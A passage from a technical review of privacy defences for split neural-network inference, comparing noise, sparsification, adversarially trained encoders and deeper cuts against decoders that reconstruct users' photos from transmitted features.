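$$\sigma = \frac{\det(J^\top J)^{1/2d}}{e^{\text{FSInfo}}\sqrt{2\pi e}},$$

where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian and $d$ is the number of pixel values. FSInfo is the entropy-based leakage measure of Deng and colleagues, and developers choose its value. Lowering it by 1 multiplies the noise by about 2.7.

The guarantee comes from this third step and covers only unbiased attackers, so it does not bound the error of realistic ones. By the measure's formula, an FSInfo of −1 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.43, but in the experiments an ordinary trained decoder reached 0.084 on CIFAR-10. An FSInfo of −2 implies an error of at least 3.2. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so an attacker who ignores the features and always guesses mid-grey has an error of at most 1.

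Another problem is that the formula gives zero noise when the phone has deleted coefficients. The encoder doesn't use those coefficients, so the determinant is zero. In practice, the researchers save time by shrinking the input and using only the diagonal of the matrix. This can avoid the zero, but it makes the noise level an approximation.

The InfoDecom experiments used ResNet-18, with only the first convolutional layer on the device. The two tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images and predicting whether people had labelled celebrity faces in the CelebA dataset as attractive. The table shows the default setting (54 coefficients, $\lambda = 10$, FSInfo −1) and the effect of changing one setting at a time.

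| Setting | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attacker's MSE | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: attacker's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.29% | 0.084 | 96.93% | 0.194 |
| 41 coefficients | 69.05% | 0.150 | 80.36% | 0.327 |
| 32 coefficients | 36.45% | 0.234 | 61.35% | 1.102 |
| $\lambda = 60$ | 59.64% | 0.089 | 86.73% | 0.213 |
| FSInfo −2 | 68.74% | 0.088 | 83.71% | 0.245 |

The best evidence for the claim about redundancy comes from skipping the first step, the deletion of ten coefficients. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.73%, although the attacker's error was almost the same (0.085). Deletion therefore kept accuracy more than ten points higher, because the encoder needed less noise to reach the same FSInfo.

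The noise did little to stop the decoder on CIFAR-10. Leaving it out lowered the attacker's mean squared error only from 0.084 to 0.083, while deleting 13 more coefficients raised the error by 78%. But this measure may overstate the protection from deleting low frequencies, because an attacker without them can still recover the outlines of a face even if the brightness is wrong. The paper shows sample reconstructions but doesn't test whether a recognition system could match the faces.

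The attack broke down on CelebA with 32 coefficients. Its error of 1.102 was higher than the error from always guessing mid-grey, and many of the reconstructions were plain red or blue. A competent attacker would have had a lower error, so the figure measures the decoder's failure rather than the privacy of the features.

*InfoDecom* also compares its defence with four others: noise based on Fisher information, noise set by FSInfo alone, Shredder, and NoPeek, which trains the encoder to make its features less statistically dependent on the input. InfoDecom had the best trade-off curve on both datasets, but the paper gives no table of values for the other four. The comparison uses one type of decoder and one cut, after a single layer, where there is a lot of redundancy to remove, so InfoDecom's lead might be smaller with a deeper cut.

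The defence also took longer to run on CelebA, at 6.64 milliseconds per photo, compared with 0.45 for Shredder and 0.26 for the encoder with no defence. The researchers used data-centre graphics cards, so a phone would probably take much longer.

### Sending only the largest values

Sparsification keeps the largest features and drops the rest, and the share kept sets its strength. Developers use it mainly to save bandwidth. It loses some accuracy because many small values can add up to useful evidence. The phone has to send each remaining value with its position so that the server can match it to the right filter and image location.

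In their August 2026 study, Hoefler and colleagues asked whether this protects the input and which part of the message leaks. They kept the largest 5% of the features from ResNet-18 and trained a separate decoder for each kind of message. They used TinyImageNet, a set of small photos of 200 kinds of things, and the face photos from their identification test, where the network had to name the person.

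| What the phone sends | TinyImageNet: accuracy | TinyImageNet: SSIM | Faces: accuracy | Faces: SSIM | Faces: right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 | 75.0% | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 52.2% | 0.435 | 74.0% | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 63.0% | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 20.0% | 0.290 | 1.1% |

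Keeping 5% of the features cut the data by about 93%, from 16 bits per feature to 1.1, and lowered accuracy by only one point. On faces, it also reduced the attacker's correct matches by about a third, but the attacker still ranked the right person first about 50 times as often as expected by chance.

Nearly all of the remaining leak came from the positions. In the smile app, the positions of the largest values show where each filter found its best matches, so they reveal where the vertical edges are even if the phone sends no values. The decoder needed both the identity of the filter that had matched and the location of the match. When Hoefler and colleagues scrambled either the order of the channels or the locations within each channel, the SSIM on TinyImageNet fell from 0.428 to about 0.13, no better than with random positions.

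Hiding only the values therefore gives very little protection. Randomising the positions for every photo stops the leak but ruins the prediction, as the last row of the table shows. Sending the same positions for every photo removes the information in the positions, but the values at those positions still leak. Fixed positions also gave only 11% accuracy on TinyImageNet with an unmodified server model.

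In an earlier paper, *Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference*, the same three researchers (Höfler, Müller and Samek, 2026) proposed making the features sparse with a small network, then adding separate noise to their values and positions. They were more optimistic there, concluding that sparsity could be turned into a powerful privacy defence. The August study tested sparsification without noise, so it doesn't contradict that result, but it does suggest that most of the protection has to come from the noise on the positions.

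Someone who tested only a search that used the encoder's weights would have concluded that positions are harmless. From the positions alone, the search reached an SSIM of 0.076 on faces, while the decoder reached 0.751. Even a decoder trained on 100 images did better than the search on TinyImageNet, scoring 0.173 compared with 0.059.

Hoefler and colleagues found that the positions accounted for most of the leakage at all four cuts they tried, in four types of network, and on larger photos of 160 by 160 pixels. The amount of leakage varied between networks, so the individual scores may not apply to another app. The server model was not retrained for sparse features, and retraining it might raise the accuracy figures. A larger gallery would lower the attacker's identification rates, while sharper photos would probably raise them.

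## Experiments with encoders trained to hide their input

Noise and deletion damage the features of a network that developers trained only for its task. Developers who control the training can instead teach the encoder to produce less revealing features. They train the encoder $E$ and the server model $f$ together to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(E, f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{privacy}}(E).$$

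The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second estimates how much the features reveal about the input, and defences of this kind differ mainly in how they calculate it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts against accuracy. When $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary network. As developers raise $\lambda$, the smile app's encoder should first lose details that the task doesn't need, such as hair texture, and then details around the mouth.

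Increasing the penalty's weight lowers the estimated leakage but may do little to reduce the actual leakage. In *InfoDecom*, for example, increasing the weight from 1 to 60 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.70% to 59.64%, while the attacker's MSE rose only from 0.0822 to 0.0887.

These defences often add no work on the phone, since only the encoder's weights change there. But the developers have to retrain both halves of the network, so someone who only has a finished model can't use them.

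### Bottlenecks and distance correlation

A bottleneck limits the features through the network's design, without a penalty term. *ResSFL*, by Li, Rakin and colleagues, adds one convolutional layer on each side of the cut. The layer on the device reduces the number of channels, and the layer on the server restores it. In VGG-11, an older image network, the device would normally send 128 channels, each an 8-by-8 grid, for a total of 8,192 numbers. With a bottleneck of eight channels, it sends 512, fewer than the 3,072 values in the image.

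On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 63.4% and raised the best decoder's error from 0.005 to 0.013. With four channels, accuracy was 58.0% and the error was 0.020. A bottleneck limits how much information the network can keep, but the training does not discourage keeping an object's outline, which helps both the classifier and the attacker.

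NoPeek adds a penalty for that. It measures the distance correlation between inputs and features, which is high when photos that are far apart also have features that are far apart. For a batch of $n$ photos, the calculation starts with a table $A$ of the distances between every pair of photos and a table $B$ of the distances between their features. From each entry it subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. With the centred tables written as $A^c$ and $B^c$, the version in *How Breakable Is Privacy* is

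$$\text{dCor}(x,z) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^c_{ij} B^c_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (A^c_{ij})^2 \; \sum_{i,j} (B^c_{ij})^2}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It needs no model of how photos are distributed and no simulated attacker, so it adds little computation to training. But a low value doesn't mean the photo is unrecoverable, because an encoder can scramble the distances by a fixed rule that a decoder can learn to reverse with enough training examples.

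### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial representation learning uses a decoder as the measure of leakage. During training, the developers play both sides. Li and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{E,\,f}\; \max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \text{SSIM}\big(D(E(x_i)),\, x_i\big),$$

where $D$ is the simulated attacker. Each batch involves two updates. With the encoder fixed, the training adjusts $D$ to make its reconstructions more similar to the photos. With $D$ fixed, it adjusts the encoder and server model to classify correctly and make those reconstructions worse. Developers can also use a simulated attacker that predicts one attribute, as Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, do.

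ResSFL combines this training with a bottleneck. Li and colleagues designed it for networks that many devices train together. In that setting, the server can attack from the first round, when the encoder still hides little. A well-equipped party therefore trains a resistant encoder in advance on another task, and the devices only fine-tune it. With an encoder trained in advance on CIFAR-10 and an eight-channel bottleneck, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 67.5%, one point below the undefended network, and the best decoder's reconstruction error was 0.050.

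The result was much worse on FaceScrub, a set of photos of about 530 actors whom the network has to name. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%, for an error of 0.021. Some of that loss comes from starting with an encoder trained on animals and vehicles, since light fine-tuning without the simulated attacker reached only 68.1%.

*PATROL* combines a simulated attacker with pruning, which removes channels that contribute little to the prediction. The smaller layers take up less memory, so the device can run more of them. The defence also penalises the encoder's Lipschitz constant $k$, the largest ratio between a change in the features and the change in the photo that caused it. For any two photos,

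$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \ge \frac{1}{k}\,\|E(x_1) - E(x_2)\|.$$

When $k$ is small, a slight error in reading the features can correspond to a large error in the photo. However, an encoder can reduce $k$ by shrinking all its features, and a decoder can scale them back up if the phone adds no noise.

The paper's task was to recognise the same vehicle in images from different surveillance cameras without revealing the driver. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 2.0% to 3.1% and the PSNR of the reconstructions fell by about 12%. On a smaller dataset, with a device that could hold only one ordinary block of ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 12.7% and PSNR by 21.5%.

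Most of the protection seems to come from the extra layers. With the simulated attacker and the Lipschitz penalty but no pruning, PSNR fell by 1.8% on the larger device and not at all on the smaller one. With pruning alone, PSNR fell by 8.3%, but accuracy also fell more than with the full defence. The paper also tested whether a classifier still recognised a vehicle in the reconstruction. This test is weak evidence about the privacy of the driver, which the defence was meant to protect.

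### Conditional entropy maximisation

Conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), the method of Xia and colleagues, uses no simulated attacker. Its penalty is their upper limit on the information that gets through the noise, which also gives a lower bound on any attacker's error. Developers can add it to another defence. The training works as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, the encoder processes every image, and the training adds Gaussian noise to the features.
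2. The training fits a mixture of $k$ bell curves to these features. Xia and colleagues use three clusters per class, so 30 for CIFAR-10, because a shallow encoder doesn't gather each class into one group.
3. For each batch, the encoder produces noisy features and the server model makes its predictions. The training assigns each image's features to the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. It updates the share and spread of each cluster. If the dataset has $N$ images, the batch has $N_b$, and $n_j$ of them fall in cluster $j$, the new share is

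$$\pi_j \leftarrow \frac{\pi_j (N - N_b) + n_j}{N}.$$

5. It calculates the CEM penalty from the shares and spreads, adds $\lambda$ times the penalty to the loss of the existing defence, and adjusts the encoder and server model to lower the total.

The penalty tightens each cluster relative to the noise, while the task loss keeps clusters with different labels apart. Because the noise has a fixed size, shrinking the features removes information, unlike in PATROL.

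### What the defences cost in one comparison

Xia and colleagues tested seven defences with and without CEM. They cut VGG-11 after its second convolutional layer, which left about a tenth of the computation on the device. Every defence had an eight-channel bottleneck, and they adjusted PATROL's pruning so that its encoder was no larger than the others. They ran two attacks, both with access to the encoder's weights and all the training images. One used a decoder with eight residual blocks, and the other trained a similar decoder together with a second network that distinguished its images from real ones.

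The table gives accuracy and the plain decoder's MSE on test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The arrows show the effect of adding CEM. On both datasets, the plain decoder did at least as well on test images as the generative attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: MSE | FaceScrub: accuracy (%) | FaceScrub: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86 | 0.0014 | 86.69 | 0.0011 |
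| Bottleneck only | 90.87 → 90.69 | 0.0041 → 0.0058 | 85.12 → 85.00 | 0.0025 → 0.0035 |
| Distance correlation | 89.52 → 89.80 | 0.0082 → 0.0093 | 83.42 → 83.78 | 0.0038 → 0.0047 |
| Dropout | 87.75 → 87.53 | 0.0104 → 0.0134 | 79.30 → 79.19 | 0.0052 → 0.0074 |
| PATROL | 89.58 → 89.67 | 0.0293 → 0.0335 | 79.18 → 79.88 | 0.0118 → 0.0185 |
| ResSFL | 89.68 → 90.11 | 0.0240 → 0.0251 | 79.60 → 79.54 | 0.0112 → 0.0148 |
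| Noise and NoPeek | 87.19 → 87.08 | 0.0159 → 0.0174 | 82.06 → 81.96 | 0.0052 → 0.0075 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.78 → 87.62 | 0.0336 → 0.0355 | 80.14 → 80.33 | 0.0155 → 0.0211 |

Noise with adversarial training raised the attacker's error the most on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, from 91.86% to 87.78%, and raised the error 24-fold, to 0.0336. On FaceScrub, it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, from 86.69% to 80.14%, but raised the error only 14-fold, to 0.0155. The typical pixel was off by 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on FaceScrub.

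Xia and colleagues suggest that faces are harder to protect because facial features are strongly correlated with identity. The server model needs details such as the shape of the nose and the spacing of the eyes to identify the person, and a decoder needs the same details to reconstruct the face. Telling a ship from a horse takes much less detail. A correct answer also reveals the person's identity to the server, so on this task a defence can only hide the rest of the photo, such as the expression or the background.

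The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. FaceScrub has about 530 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so identifying the right class in FaceScrub would require more information even if the images weren't faces. The number of classes may not explain the result, since the same defence lost only 2.7 points of accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and raised the attacker's error from 0.0022 to 0.0224, though that test used a different network. Cropped faces also resemble each other, so an attacker who guesses the average face probably starts with a lower error than one who guesses the average CIFAR-10 image, which leaves less room for the error to rise. Training a smile detector on the same face photos would be a better test. If Xia and colleagues are right, it should lose less accuracy than the network that identifies people.

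CEM's own contribution is much smaller than the total. The seven defences without CEM averaged 88.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points below the undefended network. Adding CEM left that average almost unchanged and raised the decoder's average error by about 12%, from 0.0179 to 0.0200. On FaceScrub, the defences alone had lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and CEM raised the error by about 40% at the same accuracy. When Xia and colleagues say that CEM doesn't sacrifice utility, they are comparing it with a network that has already lost accuracy to another defence.

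The choice of base defence matters more than whether CEM is added. On CIFAR-10, PATROL with CEM reached an error of 0.0335 at 89.67% accuracy, while noise with adversarial training had almost the same error at 87.78% accuracy. PATROL without CEM beat noise with NoPeek on both accuracy and error. But on FaceScrub, PATROL lost more accuracy than almost any other method.

For the two defences that use noise, CEM improved the trade-off curve at every noise variance Xia and colleagues tested, from 0.001 to 0.5. Raising CEM's weight from 0 to 16 also helped. But the size of the gain depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, adding CEM to the bottleneck raised the plain decoder's error about eightfold, from 0.0007 to 0.0059, while the generative attack's error rose only from 0.0008 to 0.0020.

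None of these tests measured whether anyone could identify the reconstructed faces. The FaceScrub reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.705 under noise with adversarial training, and CEM lowered this to 0.669. In the gallery test by Hoefler and colleagues, reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.754 were enough to identify the right person a quarter of the time. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but scores of this size don't rule out recognition.

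### Two defences with smaller reported losses

*How Breakable Is Privacy* proposes SiftFunnel, which combines several of these ideas. The encoder ends in a "funnel" with few channels, and the server expands its output. The training loss has four parts: a task loss with softened labels, the distance correlation between photos and features, a penalty for channels that duplicate each other, and a penalty on the size of the features. On a network with four convolutional blocks, split after the second, SiftFunnel shrank the encoder from about 300,000 weights to 15,000, but in the latency test the encoder took 2.2 milliseconds per image on a processor, up from 1.2.

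The paper reports accuracy losses of 2.00 to 2.92 points in its main tests. Its MSE figures are about three times what most of its PSNR figures imply on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because they add up the errors in the three colour channels. The table therefore uses PSNR. The black-box attacker built a decoder to mirror the original encoder, and the grey-box attacker adapted the decoder to SiftFunnel's changes.

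| Network and data | Accuracy lost (points) | PSNR undefended | PSNR, black-box | PSNR, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block network, CIFAR-10 | 2.79 | 32.5 dB | 14.1 dB | 16.7 dB |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.00 | 34.7 dB | 11.9 dB | 10.3 dB |
| Four-block network, FaceScrub | 2.92 | 32.4 dB | 17.3 dB | 20.1 dB |

Faces were again the hardest to protect. The grey-box attacker reconstructed them with an SSIM of 0.83, despite having trained the decoder only on photos of other people.

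The attack behind the ResNet-18 figures, which look best, was too weak. The better-informed attacker did worse there, although it could have used the simpler decoder. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers attacked the features after the server had expanded them, and PSNR rose from 10.3 to 17.6 dB and SSIM from 0.30 to 0.82. Expanding the features can't add information about the photo, so the narrow features must already have contained what this attack recovered. The paper treats access to the expanded features as an idealised assumption, but an honest-but-curious server computes them itself for every photo.

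The paper also removed SiftFunnel's parts one at a time on ResNet-18. Without the funnel, accuracy was only 0.1 points below that of the undefended network, so the narrow output accounts for nearly all the accuracy loss. Removing distance correlation weakened the protection most, raising PSNR from 10.3 to 20.5 dB. These comparisons used the same weak attack, so they may not reflect how much each part would help against a better one.

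Duan, Sun and colleagues, in *Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference*, report an even better trade-off for their defence, InfoScissors. It trains a generator to reconstruct the photo from the features, then trains the encoder so that the reconstruction is no closer to the true photo than to another chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, with only the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 before the cut, they brought SSIM below 0.2 against both a trained decoder and a white-box search, with an accuracy loss of under two points. The server's decoder had only 40 training images, although they report that the defence also worked when the server had more.

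*How Breakable Is Privacy* retested InfoScissors on its four-block network with a decoder trained on about 10,000 images. The defence reduced accuracy by 4.83 points, and the decoder's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.99. A white-box search reached only 0.13, so someone who tried only that attack would have judged the defence a success. The retest used a different network and cut from the original, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. Even so, the original figure of 0.2 is too far from 0.99 to be relied on.

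### Why a simulated attacker can miss a real one

A real decoder could score higher than the simulated attacker the encoder trained against, because the simulated attacker isn't the best possible decoder at every step. It has a fixed design and gets limited training while the encoder keeps changing. The encoder can therefore lower the simulated attacker's score either by removing information about the photo or by storing that information in a form this particular decoder can't read.

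A decoder with one layer, for example, reconstructs each patch of the image from a small neighbourhood of features. The smile app's encoder could defeat it by reversing the sign of the edge values on the left of the face whenever the right side is dark. The features would still contain the edges, and a deeper decoder that uses features from the whole face could learn the rule. InfoScissors uses a generator with just one layer, which may explain why a larger decoder succeeded against it.

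Li and colleagues built four decoders, which needed between 3.6 million and 76.2 million operations per image. When they trained the encoder against a weak decoder, that decoder's score got stuck at a very low value, so further training did little to make the encoder hide more. A strong decoder trained afterwards reconstructed the images well. Training the encoder against the strong decoder from the start did protect the images, but without a bottleneck it also greatly reduced accuracy. This training also takes a lot of computation, because the largest decoder needs over three times as much as the encoder.

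Using a weak decoder in the final test is just as misleading. On CIFAR-100, the strongest distance-correlation setting gave an MSE of 0.051 against the smallest decoder but only 0.019 against the best one. ResSFL's MSE also fell, from 0.072 to 0.050. If the distance-correlation setting had been tested only with the smallest decoder, it would have looked about as safe as ResSFL did against the best one.

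The amount of training data also matters. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the decoder's error against ResSFL was 0.0240 on new CIFAR-10 images but only 0.0146 on the images it had trained on. Against dropout, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0104 and 0.0098. The large gap for ResSFL means the decoder had partly memorised its training images, so an operator with more photos might bring the error on new images closer to 0.0146.

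Results for the same defence can also vary with how developers train it. Li and colleagues and Xia and colleagues report similar results for ResSFL on CIFAR-10, with errors above 0.02 at around 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report an error of 0.050, while Xia and colleagues measured 0.0052 with their plain decoder and 0.0020 with the generative attack, at nearly the same accuracy. Xia and colleagues' stronger attacks probably explain part of this difference. Another likely cause is that Li and colleagues first prepared their encoder on CIFAR-10, which made it more resistant than training on CIFAR-100 alone would have.

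## Experiments on where to cut the network

A phone can also protect a photo by running more layers before it sends anything. The phone and the server together still run the same layers with the same weights, so the prediction stays the same and the network doesn't need retraining. In the smile app, the phone might run ten layers instead of two and send features that respond to a raised cheek or an open mouth instead of single edges. The extra layers may discard other detail, but the phone uses more time, memory and energy, and the provider has to put more of its weights on the user's device.

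He et al. found that reconstructions got worse as they moved the cut deeper. In work first released in 2025 and revised for ICML 2026, Liu et al. argue that a deeper cut resists inversion only once the features have changed from describing parts of the image (feature-level) to describing its class (decision-level). They call the layers where this happens the Golden Partition Zone.

### Locating the change

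Their test measures how far images of the same class are spread out. If class $c$ has $N_c$ images with features $z_i$, and $\mu_c$ is the average of those features, the spread is

$$R_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c}\|z_i - \mu_c\|^2.$$

After two layers, photos of two smiling people have very different features because the faces differ. Training makes those features more similar near the end of the network. Liu and colleagues measure the spread of features within each class at each layer, divide it by the number of features, and average it over the classes. They then calculate the percentage drop from each candidate cut to the next, and the largest drop marks the main transition. This method needs a batch of labelled images but doesn't require running an attack.

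The theory behind the test is weaker than the test itself. It gives a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty about the photo. The bound uses the total variance of the features for early layers and $R_c^2$ for late ones, and it jumps at the transition. But both formulas are valid at every layer, so part of the jump comes from switching between them. Shrinking all the features would also lower $R_c^2$ without hiding anything, which is the same problem as with PATROL's penalty. The drop in $R_c^2$ is therefore best treated as a hint about which cuts to test with an attack.

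On IR-152, a very deep residual network, the test picked the step from block 48 to block 49, which is also where the attacks began to fail. VGG19 is a plain chain of 16 convolutional layers and three final ones. There the test picked the stretch from the eighth to the twelfth convolutional layer, while the researchers' own reading of the attack results had put the changes slightly before and after it. (They number the cuts by individual operations, so their depths 26, 30 and 39 come after the eighth, ninth and twelfth convolutional layers.)

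### What the attacker recovered

Liu and colleagues attacked IR-152, VGG19, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker trained a decoder on a sixth of the dataset that was held out from the network's training. The table shows the results for ordinary training. As in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, the MSE figures are about three times what the reported PSNR implies, so they should be divided by three before being compared with other studies' figures.

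| Cut | MSE, attacker's own training images | MSE, new images | SSIM, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152, block 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| IR-152, block 25 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 48 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 49 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.53 |
| IR-152, final prediction only | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.28 |
| VGG19, layer 5 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.81 |
| VGG19, layer 8 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.56 |
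| VGG19, layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.45 |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.25 |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.26 |

The paper's main result is that cutting the network at the transition gives more than four times the reconstruction error of a shallow cut. This ratio depends heavily on which cuts are compared. The error triples from block 48 to block 49 of IR-152, and increases tenfold from layer 5 to layer 12 of VGG19. It is more useful to compare each cut with the error when the attacker sees only the final prediction, which reveals little beyond the class. Cutting at block 49 of IR-152 gives a third of that error, and cutting at layer 12 of VGG19 gives about four fifths.

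VGG19's features at layer 12 are much harder to invert than IR-152's at block 49, even though VGG19 sends four times as many numbers (32,768 for an image of 12,288). Sending fewer numbers therefore doesn't explain the difference.

The result for IR-152 may also overstate how well the features are protected. At block 49, the decoder's error on its own training images was only 0.021, so training it on more photos would probably help the attacker, as with ResSFL. At layer 12 of VGG19, by contrast, the decoder did badly even on its training images.

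Liu and colleagues also tried stronger attacks on IR-152, with extra processing of the features and a decoder that used attention. These cut the error by 35% at block 40, to 0.012, and by 14% at block 50, to 0.049. The paper's figure of "66% stronger resistance" seems to refer to the attacker's smaller gain at block 50, measured in PSNR, not to the error itself. None of these attacks used a large image generator. Ren and colleagues used one to recover recognisable content from the last stage of ResNet-50.

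### When a deeper cut adds nothing

In their summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues call the belief that deeper layers are safer "not always true". The clearest evidence is the plateau in IR-152. Moving the cut from block 25 to block 48 made the phone run 23 more blocks but left the attacker's error unchanged, because residual connections keep passing earlier information along. Moving it one more block tripled the error. Testing only a few cuts could therefore have suggested either that depth doesn't matter (blocks 25, 40 and 48) or that every extra block brings large gains (blocks 48 and 49).

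The vision transformer showed no transition, as the decoder reconstructed images accurately even from the last layer's output. The model divides the image into 256 patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch through all six layers, along with one summary list for the class. If the classifier uses only the summary list, as is usual in this design, a phone that ran all six layers could send just that list without changing the classification. With an earlier cut, the server would still need the patch lists to run the remaining layers.

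Liu and colleagues also report that inversion sometimes gets easier with depth. In ResNet-50, the attacker's error fell by 38% between layers 19 and 21, and by 30% between layers 37 and 39. The later features can't hold more information about the photo, since anyone with the encoder's weights and everything the server needs at an earlier cut can calculate them. The error probably fell because layer 19 is inside a residual block, while layer 21 is the block's output, which adds back a copy of the block's input that bypassed layer 19. If the network were cut at layer 19, the phone would have to send that copy too, but the attack seems to have used only the narrow features inside the block. The experiments therefore support the claim that extra layers can be useless for privacy, but they give little reason to think that extra layers reduce it.

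### Training, data and the position of the transition

Label smoothing changes the targets that a network learns from. With ten classes and the setting used here, the target for the correct class is 0.7 instead of 1, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.3. Ordinary training stops adjusting the network for an image once the network is almost certain of the answer. Smoothing also corrects the network when it is too certain, and Liu and colleagues say this keeps drawing features of the same class together. Accuracy was slightly higher with smoothing, at 90.76% compared with 90.59% without it on IR-152, and 91.85% compared with 91.50% on VGG19.

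Smoothing's effect on privacy depended on where the network was cut. In IR-152, it lowered the attacker's error by 19% at block 8 but raised it by 38% at block 51. A developer who tested smoothing only at a shallow cut would reject it, although it would have helped at a deep one. In VGG19, smoothing raised the error by only 1% at layer 9 and by less at layer 12. According to the researchers' test, smoothing didn't move the transition in either network, so its main effect was to make the existing jump in IR-152 larger.

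The kind of image matters more. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG19 on handwritten digits, reconstructions from layer 12 had an SSIM of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for CIFAR-10 at the same cut. Even the last convolutional layer gave 0.67 for digits. Some of this is fundamental leakage, because most 7s look alike. But the attacker's training data also made a difference, as a decoder trained on letters instead of digits scored 0.75 at layer 12.

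With a VGG19 that identified people in face photos, the reconstruction error began to rise around layer 8 and rose steeply after layer 9. The deepest reconstructions became a typical frontal view of each person, so they showed little beyond the identity that the network outputs anyway. The researchers found that the transition also depends on the number of classes, so a smile detector, which has only two, would need its own test.

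A deeper cut can also make another defence more effective. Xia and colleagues cut VGG-11 after its first, second or third convolutional layer and trained each version with noise, a simulated attacker and their conditional-entropy penalty. The deeper cuts gave a much better trade-off curve, and they report substantial protection at the third with no loss of accuracy. The penalty helped at all three cuts. A deeper cut without these defences would probably not have protected the images as well, because they were still easy to reconstruct after the fifth layer of the undefended VGG19. A longer encoder gives the training more layers in which to separate what the task needs from the rest of the photo. Based on the layer sizes, adding the third layer nearly doubles the phone's computation.

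### What the device pays

Liu and colleagues measured the computing resources required for three cuts on a desktop processor limited to eight threads. A phone would be slower, but the ratios between the cuts are informative.

| | VGG19, layer 8 | VGG19, layer 9 | IR-152, block 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's MSE on new images | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Time per image | 2.60 ms | 2.65 ms | 16.11 ms |
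| Processor energy per image | 1.00 J | 1.25 J | 6.29 J |
| Memory for weights | 8.9 MiB | 13.4 MiB | 184.8 MiB |
| Share of the network's weights | 1.7% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Data sent | 256 KB | 128 KB | 32 KB |

VGG19 cut after layer 9 resists the attack slightly better than IR-152 cut at block 49, and it takes about a sixth of the time and uses a fifth of the energy. The two networks are about equally accurate on CIFAR-10. On harder tasks, residual networks like IR-152 are often more accurate than plain ones like VGG19, so choosing a plain network for its early transition could cause the loss of accuracy that a deeper cut was meant to avoid.

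The 2.5% figure understates how much computation the VGG19 cut requires of the phone. About 86% of the network's weights are in its three final layers, which need little arithmetic, while the early layers reuse a few weights at every position in the image. Calculated from the layer sizes, a phone that runs the first nine layers does about 58% of the network's arithmetic. Cutting at layer 12, which gives much stronger protection, would require the phone to do about 84% of the arithmetic, hold 7.6% of the weights and use 40 MiB of memory.

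Cutting the network at a later layer adds computation on the device instead of lowering accuracy. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, noise with a simulated attacker raised the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 to 0.034 and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, with roughly a tenth of the computation on the device. Cutting VGG19 at layer 12 gives an error of about 0.046 on the same scale and doesn't reduce accuracy, but the phone has to do most of the computation. The two errors are only roughly comparable because the networks, image sizes and attackers differ.

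A deeper cut can save energy by sending less data, though perhaps not enough to offset the extra computation on the device. *P3SL* (2025), a study of devices that train a split network together, found that deeper cuts in a similar network leaked less and used less energy for communication, but still raised the device's total energy use. Deeper cuts can add relatively little delay if the network connection is slow. For a language model on a desktop graphics card, *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reported that each extra local layer adds about 3 milliseconds per token, while the trip to the server and back takes about 100 milliseconds.

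The provider also gives up control of the weights it puts on the phone. A user who extracts them can copy that part of the model, and an attacker who obtains them has white-box access to the encoder. The share of weights on the phone is only a crude measure of this loss, because someone with the first 49 blocks of IR-152 lacks only two blocks and the final layers, and could probably train replacements.

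### Sending only the answer

At the extreme, the phone runs the whole network and sends only the prediction. When Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from IR-152's ten class probabilities, the error was 0.169, and the best of several adjustments to the attack lowered it only to 0.163. Sending only the name of the most likely class would reveal even less.

Accuracy is still the same as the original network's. For VGG19, the phone would do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as with a cut after layer 9, but it would have to hold 40 times as many weights, or 533 MiB. The provider would also have to hand over the entire model. Large models reach the limit sooner. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that cutting a 32-layer language model after layer 30 leaves over 90% of the computation on the device, which defeats the purpose of using a server. If the phone can run the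 whole network and the answer is only for the user, it doesn't need to send anything.

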